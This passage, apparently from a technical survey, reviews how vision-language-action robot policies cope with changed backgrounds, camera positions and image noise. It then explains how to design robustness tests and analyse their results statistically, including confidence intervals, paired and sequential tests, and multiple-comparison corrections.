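Adding a wrist camera made no difference to OpenVLA-OFT's success with new backgrounds, but raised it from 51.4% to 76.7% under noise and from 16.8% to 59.7% when the third-person camera moved. The wrist view stays the same in the camera test, so the policy can still rely on it. However, policies in *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, were highly sensitive to small movements of the wrist camera itself.

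Some of the resistance to new backgrounds may come from memorised positions. A policy that has learned where an object always stands can reach it largely without distinguishing it from the background. Several policies coped well with extra objects but did much worse when the target moved. When Fei and colleagues changed both the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the policies usually went for the original object. The policies still depended on their cameras, since success fell to nearly zero when all the images were black.

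### Training on the changes themselves

Fei and colleagues then continued training the mixed version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories, which they made by replaying the original demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the successful replays. Replaying demonstrations works for a new texture, camera angle or extra object, because the right movements stay the same, but not when the arm or the target starts somewhere else. The extra data didn't include changes to either starting position.

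On the final benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, the camera score rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, the noise score from 78.6% to 89.3% and the background score from 91.0% to 93.9%. The score for new starting positions rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera result shows that the altered images usually contained enough information for the task, so the earlier failures were mostly due to defects in the policies. But the training angles differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees, so the result is weak evidence about performance at angles far outside the training range.

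Changes also interact. Let $s_0$ be the success rate without changes, $s_1$ and $s_2$ the rates with one change each, and $s_{12}$ the rate with both. The measure that Fei and colleagues use has the same sign as

$$s_{12}\,s_0 - s_1\,s_2$$

If two changes acted independently, and separately left 80% and 60% of the original success, together they would leave 48%. In 2,000 trials per condition with OpenVLA-OFT, pairs of changes consistently did more harm than their separate effects would predict. Stone and colleagues saw the same pattern in policies trained from scratch.

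### A policy that ignores paint but not the camera

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the most lopsided results on this benchmark. Its policy, w²VLA, separates knowledge about objects from knowledge about movements. A frozen vision-language model compares the target's name with each patch of the image to produce a heatmap of the target's location. The policy then adjusts its planned movement based on the general view, then the heatmap, and then the name of the skill, such as "rotate". The general view is removed half the time during training so that the policy can't link each skill to the look of one object.

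The table compares it with $\pi_{0.5}$, whose figures come from another paper, and with two versions of OTTER, which also keeps its vision-language model frozen.

| Policy | Unchanged | Background | Noise | Lighting | Camera | Robot start | Language | Layout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 96.1 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| OTTER with CLIP | 71.2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 43.2 | 47.6 | 15.0 | 53.8 |
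| OTTER with MetaCLIP 2 | 77.2 | 68.6 | 60.4 | 70.8 | 49.1 | 47.6 | 20.6 | 52.3 |
| w²VLA | 88.6 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 87.0 | 9.8 | 59.9 | 88.6 | 67.3 |

w²VLA lost 1.1 points with new backgrounds and 0.5 with noise, but 78.8 when the camera moved. Tsagkas and colleagues trace the collapse to the heatmap. Suppose that in training an object 30 cm to the robot's right always appears in column 150 of the image, and one at 40 cm in column 200. The policy learns to turn columns into distances. Repainting the wall leaves the object in column 150, so the hand still goes to 30 cm. If someone moves the camera so that the same object appears in column 200, the hand reaches 10 cm too far. The feature that makes the policy indifferent to paint ties it to one camera position. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest expressing the target's location in three-dimensional coordinates instead, which would require depth and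 a calibrated camera.

The small losses are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because in these tests w²VLA received the target's exact outline from the simulator instead of the heatmap. The substitution was made because some LIBERO objects don't resemble their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box). The outline stays correct under any wallpaper or blur, but a real heatmap might not. The outline also stays correct when the camera moves, so a wrong outline can't explain the collapse in that test, which makes the collapse a more convincing result than the small losses.

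Averaging over the seven changes would hide large differences between policies. w²VLA and OpenVLA-OFT have nearly the same total score, 69.7% and 69.6%, but when the camera changes w²VLA scores 9.8% and OpenVLA-OFT scores 56.4%. From new starting positions, w²VLA does almost twice as well as OpenVLA-OFT.

### Policies that predict future images

Many policies from 2026 are world-action models, which learn to predict what the cameras will show as well as what to do. Those that predict whole future frames can be fragile. *ResWAM* (2026) reports that one such model, Fast-WAM, scored 53.7% with changed backgrounds and 37.7% with image noise, while another, Motus, scored 44.9% and 26.2%. ResWAM predicts only how the features from a pretrained image encoder will change, and it scored 98.3% and 85.6%. The paper attributes the low scores to rebuilding whole frames, which favours the background, as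 it does in world models trained from scratch.

The three policies differ in other ways, so a better test is to change the prediction target of one policy. *Robust-WAM* (2026) did roughly this by giving Fast-WAM a target based on the meaning of the scene. The noise score rose by 18.9 points, the camera score by 12.4 and the background score by 10.3, but the score for new starting positions didn't improve. Predicting the future isn't harmful in itself, since all four ways of adding it to a VLA in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) raised the overall LIBERO-Plus score.

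High background scores still don't carry over to camera changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 94.1% with new backgrounds but 60.9% with a moved camera.

### RobustVLA: training against the most harmful change

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, fine-tune $\pi_0$ with altered inputs and altered actions together. $\pi_0$ normally learns as follows. Take a demonstrated action $A$ and a list of random numbers $\varepsilon$, and mix them as $A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\varepsilon$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1. From this mixture and the observation $o$, the network $v$ has to work out the difference between the two:

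$$L(o, A) = \big\| v(A^\tau, o) - (\varepsilon - A) \big\|^2$$

RobustVLA adds two terms:

$$L(o, A) + L(\omega(o), A) + \max_{\|\delta\| \le 0.03} L(o, A + \delta)$$

The first two terms follow SVEA in using the same target for a clean observation and an altered one, $\omega(o)$. The second term also includes a tiny worst-case change to the pixels. The third adds to the demonstrated action the small error $\delta$ that most increases the loss, to prepare the policy for inaccurate motors.

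At each training step $n$, the software picks the kind of alteration $i$ with the highest value of

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $r_i$ is how much that alteration has recently raised the loss, $n_i$ is how often training has used it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. The rule favours harmful alterations but returns now and then to neglected ones.

Guo and colleagues tested 17 changes on LIBERO. The table gives success rates in percent for the nine that affect the image or the surroundings. BYOVLA removes distracting regions from the image while the robot is working.

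| Change | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_0$ with BYOVLA | Alterations chosen at random | RobustVLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 96.0 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| Random error on every pixel | 51.4 | 58.7 | 64.1 | 93.8 |
| Dead pixels (10%) | 20.8 | 43.1 | 54.5 | 93.8 |
| Mild blur | 93.7 | 95.2 | 88.7 | 95.5 |
| Colour changes | 61.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 69.5 |
| Rotated image | 73.3 | 77.7 | 85.9 | 94.4 |
| Shifted image | 74.6 | 70.4 | 72.3 | 92.7 |
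| Irrelevant objects | 93.1 | 93.7 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| Lighting | 94.3 | 95.0 | 89.0 | 95.6 |
| Pushes on the robot | 37.1 | 37.3 | 31.9 | 40.8 |

A good score on one kind of image noise is poor evidence of robustness to another. The "noise" category in LIBERO-Plus includes blur and fog but no random pixel errors. $\pi_0$ had a 79.4% success rate under that benchmark's blur and fog, but only 20.8% when a tenth of the pixels in its input images were stuck at black or white.

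RobustVLA raised the average over the six image changes from 62.6% to 90.0%. Without the rule for choosing alterations, the average was 75.6%. Training against action errors alone gave an average of 62.0%, which gives little support to the paper's suggestion that robustness to one type of change benefits the others. Training used input alterations from the same list as the tests. Performance under pushes on the robot, which the paper says were absent from training, improved by only 3.7 points. None of the 17 changes replaces the background.

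The gains also depend on the model. For OpenVLA, used in place of $\pi_0$, success rose from 0.8% to 60.9% under random pixel error but only from 22.3% to 26.6% with rotated images.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$ and RobustVLA on 25 demonstrations per task and tested them on a real robot arm, with ten trials for each of four types of disturbance. They added image noise in software and changed the surroundings with a neon light and irrelevant objects. When lifting a blue bowl, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5% of trials and $\pi_0$ in 37.5%. Using 100 demonstrations narrowed the gap, with success rates of 95% and 65%.

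### Removing everything but the named objects

Vo and colleagues leave the policy's training objective alone and filter its images instead:

1. One network outlines every object in the views from the base and wrist cameras.
2. The software writes a number on each outlined object in the base view, and a vision-language model picks the numbers of the objects that the instruction involves.
3. The vision-language model finds the same objects in the wrist view, using cut-out pictures from the base view as a reference.
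4. Another network estimates the distance to each point in both images.
5. The policy receives only the distances for the chosen objects, with everything else blank.

The filter uses pretrained networks that stay fixed while the policy learns. DeGuV also uses depth to hide the background, but it learns its mask from the reward.

The background tests used a real robot arm with one object on the table and an instruction that matched it. The four conditions were a tablecloth with a new colour and pattern, a new backdrop behind the table, coloured papers scattered on the table, and the tablecloth and backdrop together. Each policy had 50 trials per condition. $\pi_0$ with filtered images succeeded in at least 80% of trials in every condition, with a margin of error of about 11 points at 80%. Success rates fell much more for the unfiltered policies. Changes to the tabletop generally hurt them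 more than a new backdrop did, and adding the backdrop to the tablecloth made almost no difference.

$\pi_{0.5}$ was the least robust of the unfiltered policies. On a real table, its success rate fell sharply with the new backdrop and almost to zero with the coloured papers, although it scored 95.2% with new backgrounds in the simulated LIBERO-Plus tests. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned every policy with the same settings, which may not have suited $\pi_{0.5}$, and loose papers are a different challenge from new textures.

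Selecting the objects seems to matter more than converting them to depth, at least in clutter. With four other objects on the table, $\pi_0$ succeeded 5% of the time without the filter, 83% with filtered colour images and 85% with filtered depth. For objects absent from training, the success rates were 11%, 70% and 78%. Vo and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison with new backgrounds.

With the filter, a control cycle takes 0.62 to 0.78 seconds, of which $\pi_0$ accounts for 0.15. If the system skips the search for objects when nothing in the scene has changed, whole trials take about 13% longer than without the filter. The first network may outline two objects as one when they are close together. The policy also can't steer around other objects, because the filter shows it only the named ones.

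### Do simulated rankings hold on real robots?

A simulated test is useful for choosing between policies if it ranks them as tests on a real robot would. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, ran the largest comparison, with more than 10,000 real trials. They trained OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation on five two-armed tasks, varying different aspects of the scene. The real tests used three table coverings, three lighting positions, irrelevant objects, unseen objects and new positions. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the five tasks.

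| Varied in training | Unseen simulated scenes | Real robot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 19 | 7 |
| Irrelevant objects | 22 | 8 |
| Lighting | 26 | 13 |
| Background | 27 | 15 |
| Camera position | 33 | 21 |
| Table height | 39 | 27 |
| Height, camera and irrelevant objects | 40 | 28 |
| Height, camera and lighting | 45 | 31 |
| Height, camera and background | 46 | 34 |
| All five | 53 | 38 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the success rates in simulation were too high throughout. On a task with a hammer, the policy trained with all five variations succeeded 49% of the time in simulation and 11.5% on the robot.

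Jin and colleagues conclude that varying the camera and table height helps more than varying appearance, but this depends partly on how often the scene changes. In the table, each variation stays fixed for a whole episode. Changing the background at every time step instead raised real-world success from 15% to 21%, the same as varying the camera once per episode. Changing the camera at every time step raised success from 21% to 27%.

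A video model can serve as the simulator. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) edited a photograph of a real scene, for example adding a red, green or blue cloth. The Veo video model then predicted what the cameras would show as the policy acted, and people judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

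For their best policy, the video model predicted that extra objects would do the least harm, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. Tests on the real robot gave almost exactly the same order. To measure disagreement, the team took, for each condition, the largest real difference in success that the video model had ranked in the wrong order. These differences averaged 0.06, or six percentage points. Predictions for different policies on new backgrounds also correlated strongly with real success, but the predicted success rates were too low, whereas those from Jin and colleagues' simulator were too high. The video model also sometimes generated objects that weren't there while the gripper was handling something else.

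Two other comparisons support the same conclusion, though neither isolates the effect of the background. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reconstructed real scenes in a simulator and picked the better of two policies in eight of nine cases. *RoboLab* ranked four policies in the same order as a real-robot benchmark, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

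## How to design and score a robustness test

When a policy scores lower after its inputs change, the change may not be the cause. For example, a lamp may have moved since the last test, or the policy may have done badly by chance in ten trials. A good test is designed to rule out such explanations and uses a score that shows any failure the change causes.

### A protocol

Suppose a lab wants to know whether a policy that puts cups on a shelf will still work after someone repaints the wall. The test could go as follows:

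1. Fix the task. Before the first trial, write down what counts as success, the time limit and the starting positions.
2. Change one factor, here the colour of the wall, and keep everything else the same.
3. Hold out the test colours. Nobody may use them to train the policy, adjust its settings or choose between versions of it.
4. Include an unchanged control by running the policy in front of the old wall too, in the same session, alternating between old and new.
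5. Run reference policies, including an oracle baseline and a trivial policy that ignores its inputs.
6. Test combinations of changes once the effect of each one is known.

The first step, defining success, is easy to neglect. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three observers called this a failure and the third a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and that someone else score the trials.

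The same paper shows why the control must be recent. A shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but after the lab was reorganised, it succeeded in none of 8 trials from the same starting positions. Anyone who had tested a new tablecloth that day and compared the result with the old 13 out of 20 would have attributed the drop to the tablecloth.

Starting positions also affect the scores. Two shirt-folding policies always succeeded from three of the five positions and mostly failed from a fourth, so testing them from different mixes of positions could have produced a large difference between their success rates. To avoid this, *Mulligan* (2026), a method for collecting robot training data, tests all its policies from a shared list of held-out starting states, in one session and under anonymous labels. In a background test, such labels can hide which policy is running, but the evaluator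 can still see which background is in use.

A fixed set of held-out variants becomes less useful as researchers get to know it. Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, propose publishing the rule that generates the tests and drawing the tests only at evaluation time. In their example, a program randomly fills a 12-compartment shelf from up to 82 kinds of door, drawer and other insert. Each layout has a number from which any lab can rebuild it. The same approach would work for wall backgrounds, by drawing 30 pictures from a large collection on the day of the test. Holding out a whole kind of change is also useful, since a policy trained on overlaid photographs has an advantage when the test uses natural videos.

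An oracle baseline shows whether the changed inputs are the main problem. In Liu and colleagues' Hopper hop task, they were not. Six factors make 15 pairs and 20 triples, so most labs can test only the combinations they expect in use. Labs should compare the result for each combination with the product of the separate effects, because combined changes have often done more harm than that product predicts.

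### Matching the test to the change

| Change | Test | Control | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated input | Freeze, shift or zero the copy while the original stays correct | Copy still agrees with the original | Trained on the original alone |
| Irrelevant inputs | Add random and slowly drifting channels before training | Same training without them | Oracle with only the relevant inputs |
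| Input added or lost after training | Add a useful channel and a useless one; remove sensors singly and together | Same episodes with the original inputs | Trained with the new set of inputs |
| Noise on readings | Several levels, scaled to each channel's normal spread; both fresh and constant errors | No added noise | Trained at the same noise level |
| New background | Unseen pictures that leave the task objects visible | Training background, same session | Trained on varied backgrounds |

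The reference policies in the last column show what score is attainable, which matters most for lost sensors and noise.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The average success rate in KAGE-Bench fell from 0.90 to 0.42 with new backgrounds. The absolute gap is $0.90 - 0.42 = 0.48$, or 48 percentage points. The relative gap is $0.48/0.90$, or 53% of the original success rate. A reader who mistook the 53% for percentage points would think the success rate fell to 0.37.

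A third way to report this result is the failure rate, which rose almost sixfold, from 10% to 58%. This can be the most useful figure for a reliable policy, since a fall in success rate from 0.99 to 0.95 is only 4 points but means five times as many failures.

Training runs that never learn the task affect the two gaps differently. Suppose one run in ten fails completely and the other nine drop from 1.00 to 0.47. The averages are again 0.90 and 0.42. The relative gap of 53% is correct for the nine working policies, but the absolute gap of 48 points understates their loss by 5 points.

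Relative gaps make sense only if zero means no performance. When one background picture replaced another in KAGE-Bench, the return went from −28 to −198, which would be a "loss" of about 600%. A normalised score avoids this problem:

$$\frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{best}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $J$ is the policy's return, and the other two terms are the returns of a random policy and the best known one. Cherepanov and colleagues report a return of −3,892 for a random policy, and the best policies score about −10. On this scale the return falls from 0.995 to 0.952. The drop seems small because random jumping loses so many points in this game, so the results should include both reference returns.

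Both kinds of gap can make a useless policy look robust. If policy A's score falls from 0.05 to 0.04 and policy B's falls from 0.90 to 0.60, A has the smaller gap by either measure, but B is far better in both settings. Reporting each policy's score in both settings, along with the gap, prevents this mistake.

A test average that includes the training condition can overstate robustness. In one KAGE-Bench experiment, a quarter of the test episodes used the black training background and the rest used white, red or green, so a policy that failed on every new colour could still score 25%.

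### Return, success and partial progress

A trivial baseline shows how much of a score a policy can get without skill. In KAGE-Bench, always pressing right and jump succeeds more often than the average trained policy does on new backgrounds, so that average is not evidence that the policies use the picture. When policies are ranked by return instead, constant jumping is worse than even the random policy, which never succeeds. On a real robot, the baseline could be a replay of recorded movements, as in Pei and colleagues' assembly trials.

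Success rates don't show where a policy fails, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues have the evaluator answer a list of yes-or-no questions after each trial. One policy for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It had trouble lifting the pancake afterwards. In a background test, such a list could show whether the robot fails to find the object or finds it and then drops it.

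Partial progress can also hide a failure, as it did for the KAGE-Bench agent without colour, so it is best reported alongside the success rate, not instead of it. Measures taken inside the network, such as Luo and colleagues' denoising factor, can help explain a drop in performance but don't show how well the policy does the task.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A policy's performance under changed conditions can rise and fall between checkpoints, the copies saved during training. Cherepanov and colleagues score each run by its best checkpoint under the test conditions to find out whether a method can close the gap at all, without the result depending on an arbitrary choice of checkpoint. This score is a reasonable estimate of what the method can achieve, but not of how it would perform in use.

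Picking the best of several noisy scores also inflates the result. Suppose three checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 20 trials. The best score will average 59%. *SuperSuit* (2026), a study of a robot teleoperation system, used this procedure on a real robot and acknowledges the upward bias. For one comparison, it also reports results at every checkpoint. A policy whose outputs were changes in joint angles had 8, 8 and 7 successes at the three checkpoints, and one whose outputs were absolute angles had 1, 0 and 0. Since the difference appears at every checkpoint, picking the best one can't explain it.

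To estimate how a policy will perform in use, a lab can divide the walls not used in training into a validation set and a test set. It uses the validation walls to choose a checkpoint, then runs that checkpoint once on the test walls. If it has only the training wall, it can decide in advance which checkpoint to use, such as the last one.

*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how robot policies encode actions, chooses checkpoints by how accurately they predict held-out recorded actions. This avoids using the test results to choose, but prediction accuracy is a risky guide when causal confusion is possible.

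### Training runs, test conditions and episodes

A success rate varies for three main reasons. Training runs with different random starting weights produce different policies, some background walls are harder than others, and the same policy in front of the same wall succeeds in some episodes and fails in others. Running more episodes reduces only the last kind of variation.

Gläßer and colleagues work this out for test conditions. If an experimenter samples $K$ conditions and runs $n$ trials in each, the variance of the average score is

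$$\frac{\sigma^2 + B/n}{K}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true success rate between conditions and $B$ is the average variance of a single trial within a condition. Suppose a policy's success rate averages 50% over all possible walls, with a standard deviation of 20 points between walls. Then $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and $B = 0.21$. Ten walls with ten trials each give a standard error of 7.8 points. A hundred walls with one trial each give 5.0 points for the same number of trials. With only ten walls, even unlimited trials can't reduce the error below 6.3 points.

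Testing a policy on five new walls with 20 trials each gives five observations of how it handles a new wall, not 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, likewise says that the number of objects is the count that matters for claims about unseen objects.

The formula also applies to training runs. If success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, testing one trained policy for 1,000 episodes estimates the training method's average success rate with a standard error of 20 points. Testing ten policies from separate runs for 100 episodes each reduces the standard error to 6.5 points. Researchers who recommend a training method need to account for this variation, but a lab can ignore it if it will deploy one particular policy.

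"Seed" can mean the number that starts either a training run or a test episode, which often obscures the difference between the two. *Beyond Reconstruction* uses ten seeds with 30 episodes each on some tasks, but these seeds set the starting conditions of the test and involve no extra training. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports the spread over three training runs and a separate interval for the uncertainty due to a finite number of test episodes.

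Three training runs are usually too few. *CRAX* (2026), which presents a fast simulator for safe reinforcement learning, trained every method 20 times on eight tasks. The margin of error of the 95% interval was about 90% of the average score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank little with more runs. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to have similar scores. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it took about 20 runs to get reliable intervals and about 30 to get a reliable average.

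*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2021), suggests a way to calculate a confidence interval for the overall score when there are many tasks but only a few runs of each. The method draws runs at random within each task, with replacement, recalculates the overall score, and repeats this many times. The spread of these scores gives the interval. The intervals were accurate with about ten runs per task but too narrow with three.

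The paper also uses the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and is less sensitive to outliers. In a robustness test, the outliers may be the important runs. If two of eight policies fail completely on a new wall and the other six succeed 90% of the time, the ordinary mean is 68% but the interquartile mean is 90%. It is safer to show every run's score as well.

### What ten trials can show

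Real-robot papers often report ten or 20 trials. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a success rate from few trials. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent trials, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
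|---|---:|---:|
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.49–0.94 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.24–0.76 |
| 80 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.71–0.87 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.40–0.60 |

The first two intervals overlap widely. If the old and new walls were equally difficult and the policy succeeded in 13 of the 20 trials, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 and 5 about 35% of the time. With 100 trials on each wall, the intervals don't overlap.

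Two conditions can differ even when their intervals overlap, and testing the difference directly is more sensitive. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences smaller than 10 points. That is optimistic, because near 50% success, the difference between two rates measured over 100 episodes each has a margin of error of about 14 points. Detecting a true 10-point difference 80% of the time takes nearly 400 episodes per condition.

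Pairing the trials can reduce these numbers. The policy starts from the same 30 positions in front of each wall, and McNemar's test uses only the positions where the outcomes differ. Suppose the policy succeeds with both walls from 15 positions, fails with both from six, succeeds with only the old wall from eight, and succeeds with only the new wall from one. The totals are 23 and 16 successes out of 30. If the walls were equally difficult, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. A test that ignores the pairing gives 10%, which would usually count as inconclusive.

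All these calculations require independent observations. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, the robot does one job after another without a reset, so a single dropped part that blocks the next three jobs may look like four independent failures. The paper therefore recommends treating the whole run as one observation or correcting for the dependence between jobs.

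### Stopping a test early

The usual 5% error rate of a standard test applies only when the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and tests once. Checking the results after every trial and stopping as soon as the test shows a difference leads to false differences more often than that. So does adding ten more trials because the first ten were inconclusive.

Sequential tests let evaluators check results repeatedly as trials proceed. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called STEP for trials that end in either success or failure. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate. For each trial, a program calculates in advance which combinations of successes would be strong enough evidence to stop, while keeping the total risk of a false result within the chosen rate.

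One experiment applied STEP to a policy for cleaning up a spill. The policy succeeded in 80% of 50 trials with a white towel and a short blue mug like those in training, but in 28% with a checkered towel and a tall cyan mug. With the maximum set at 50 trials, STEP detected the difference after the first eight in each condition. But the experiment changed two objects at once, and a taller mug may also need a different grasp, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of appearance.

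In a second test, irrelevant objects were on the table in 20% of trials under one condition and 40% under the other. The pretrained policy Octo succeeded in 68% and 59% of trials, respectively. STEP reached no decision after 100 trials in each condition, and Snyder and colleagues estimate that it would have taken a maximum of about 500.

The design made this test unnecessarily hard. Only an extra 20% of trials contained the objects, so a 9-point difference would mean that the objects lower success by $9/0.2 = 45$ points when they are present. If the effect is that large, comparing trials with the objects to trials without them would need only about 20 trials per condition.

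Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended sequential testing to partial progress and returns with a method called N-SCORE. Let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the scores from one trial with the old wall and one with the new wall, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A running total $X$ starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the evaluator updates it:

$$X \leftarrow X \times \big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big)$$

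The evaluator must choose $\xi$, a number between 0 and 1, before seeing the pair's results. If the policy is no better with the old wall, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop when $X$ reaches 20 and conclude that the new wall lowers the score. With $\xi = 0.5$ and scores of 0 or 1, a pair in which the policy succeeds only with the old wall multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and a pair in which it succeeds only with the new wall halves $X$. Eight pairs of the first kind and none of the second bring $X$ to 25.6, which is enough to stop. N-SCORE adjusts $\xi$ as results come in to reach a decision sooner.

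Comparing two conditions often takes fewer trials when the test scores partial progress instead of only success or failure. On five simulated tasks with a limit of 2,000 trials in total, N-SCORE with progress scores used 598 trials, while STEP with success or failure used 1,280. On five real-robot tasks with a limit of 500, they used 286 and 376, respectively. These savings apply to comparing how much progress each condition allows, not whether the robot finishes.

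### Comparing many policies or conditions

If one policy is tested under seven kinds of change, and the tests are independent with a 5% false-alarm rate each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^7$, or 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, allowing each about 0.7%. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) applies it to every pair of policies it compares. Ranking ten policies involves 45 pairs, so each would be allowed only 0.11%, and each comparison would need more trials.

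*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials by reusing the error allowance. Each pair of policies starts with a share of the 5% allowance, and once there is enough evidence to order one pair, its share passes to the others. The method also chooses which policy to run next, so that fewer trials go to clear comparisons and more to close ones. The evaluator can stop at any time with a partial ranking, and the chance of any wrong ordering in it stays below 5%. In tests on existing robot data, AnyRank needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other methods with the same guarantee.

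Simulator results can set the initial shares, with larger shares going to the pairs that look easiest to separate. If the simulator is wrong, the ranking may take more real trials, but the 5% limit still holds.
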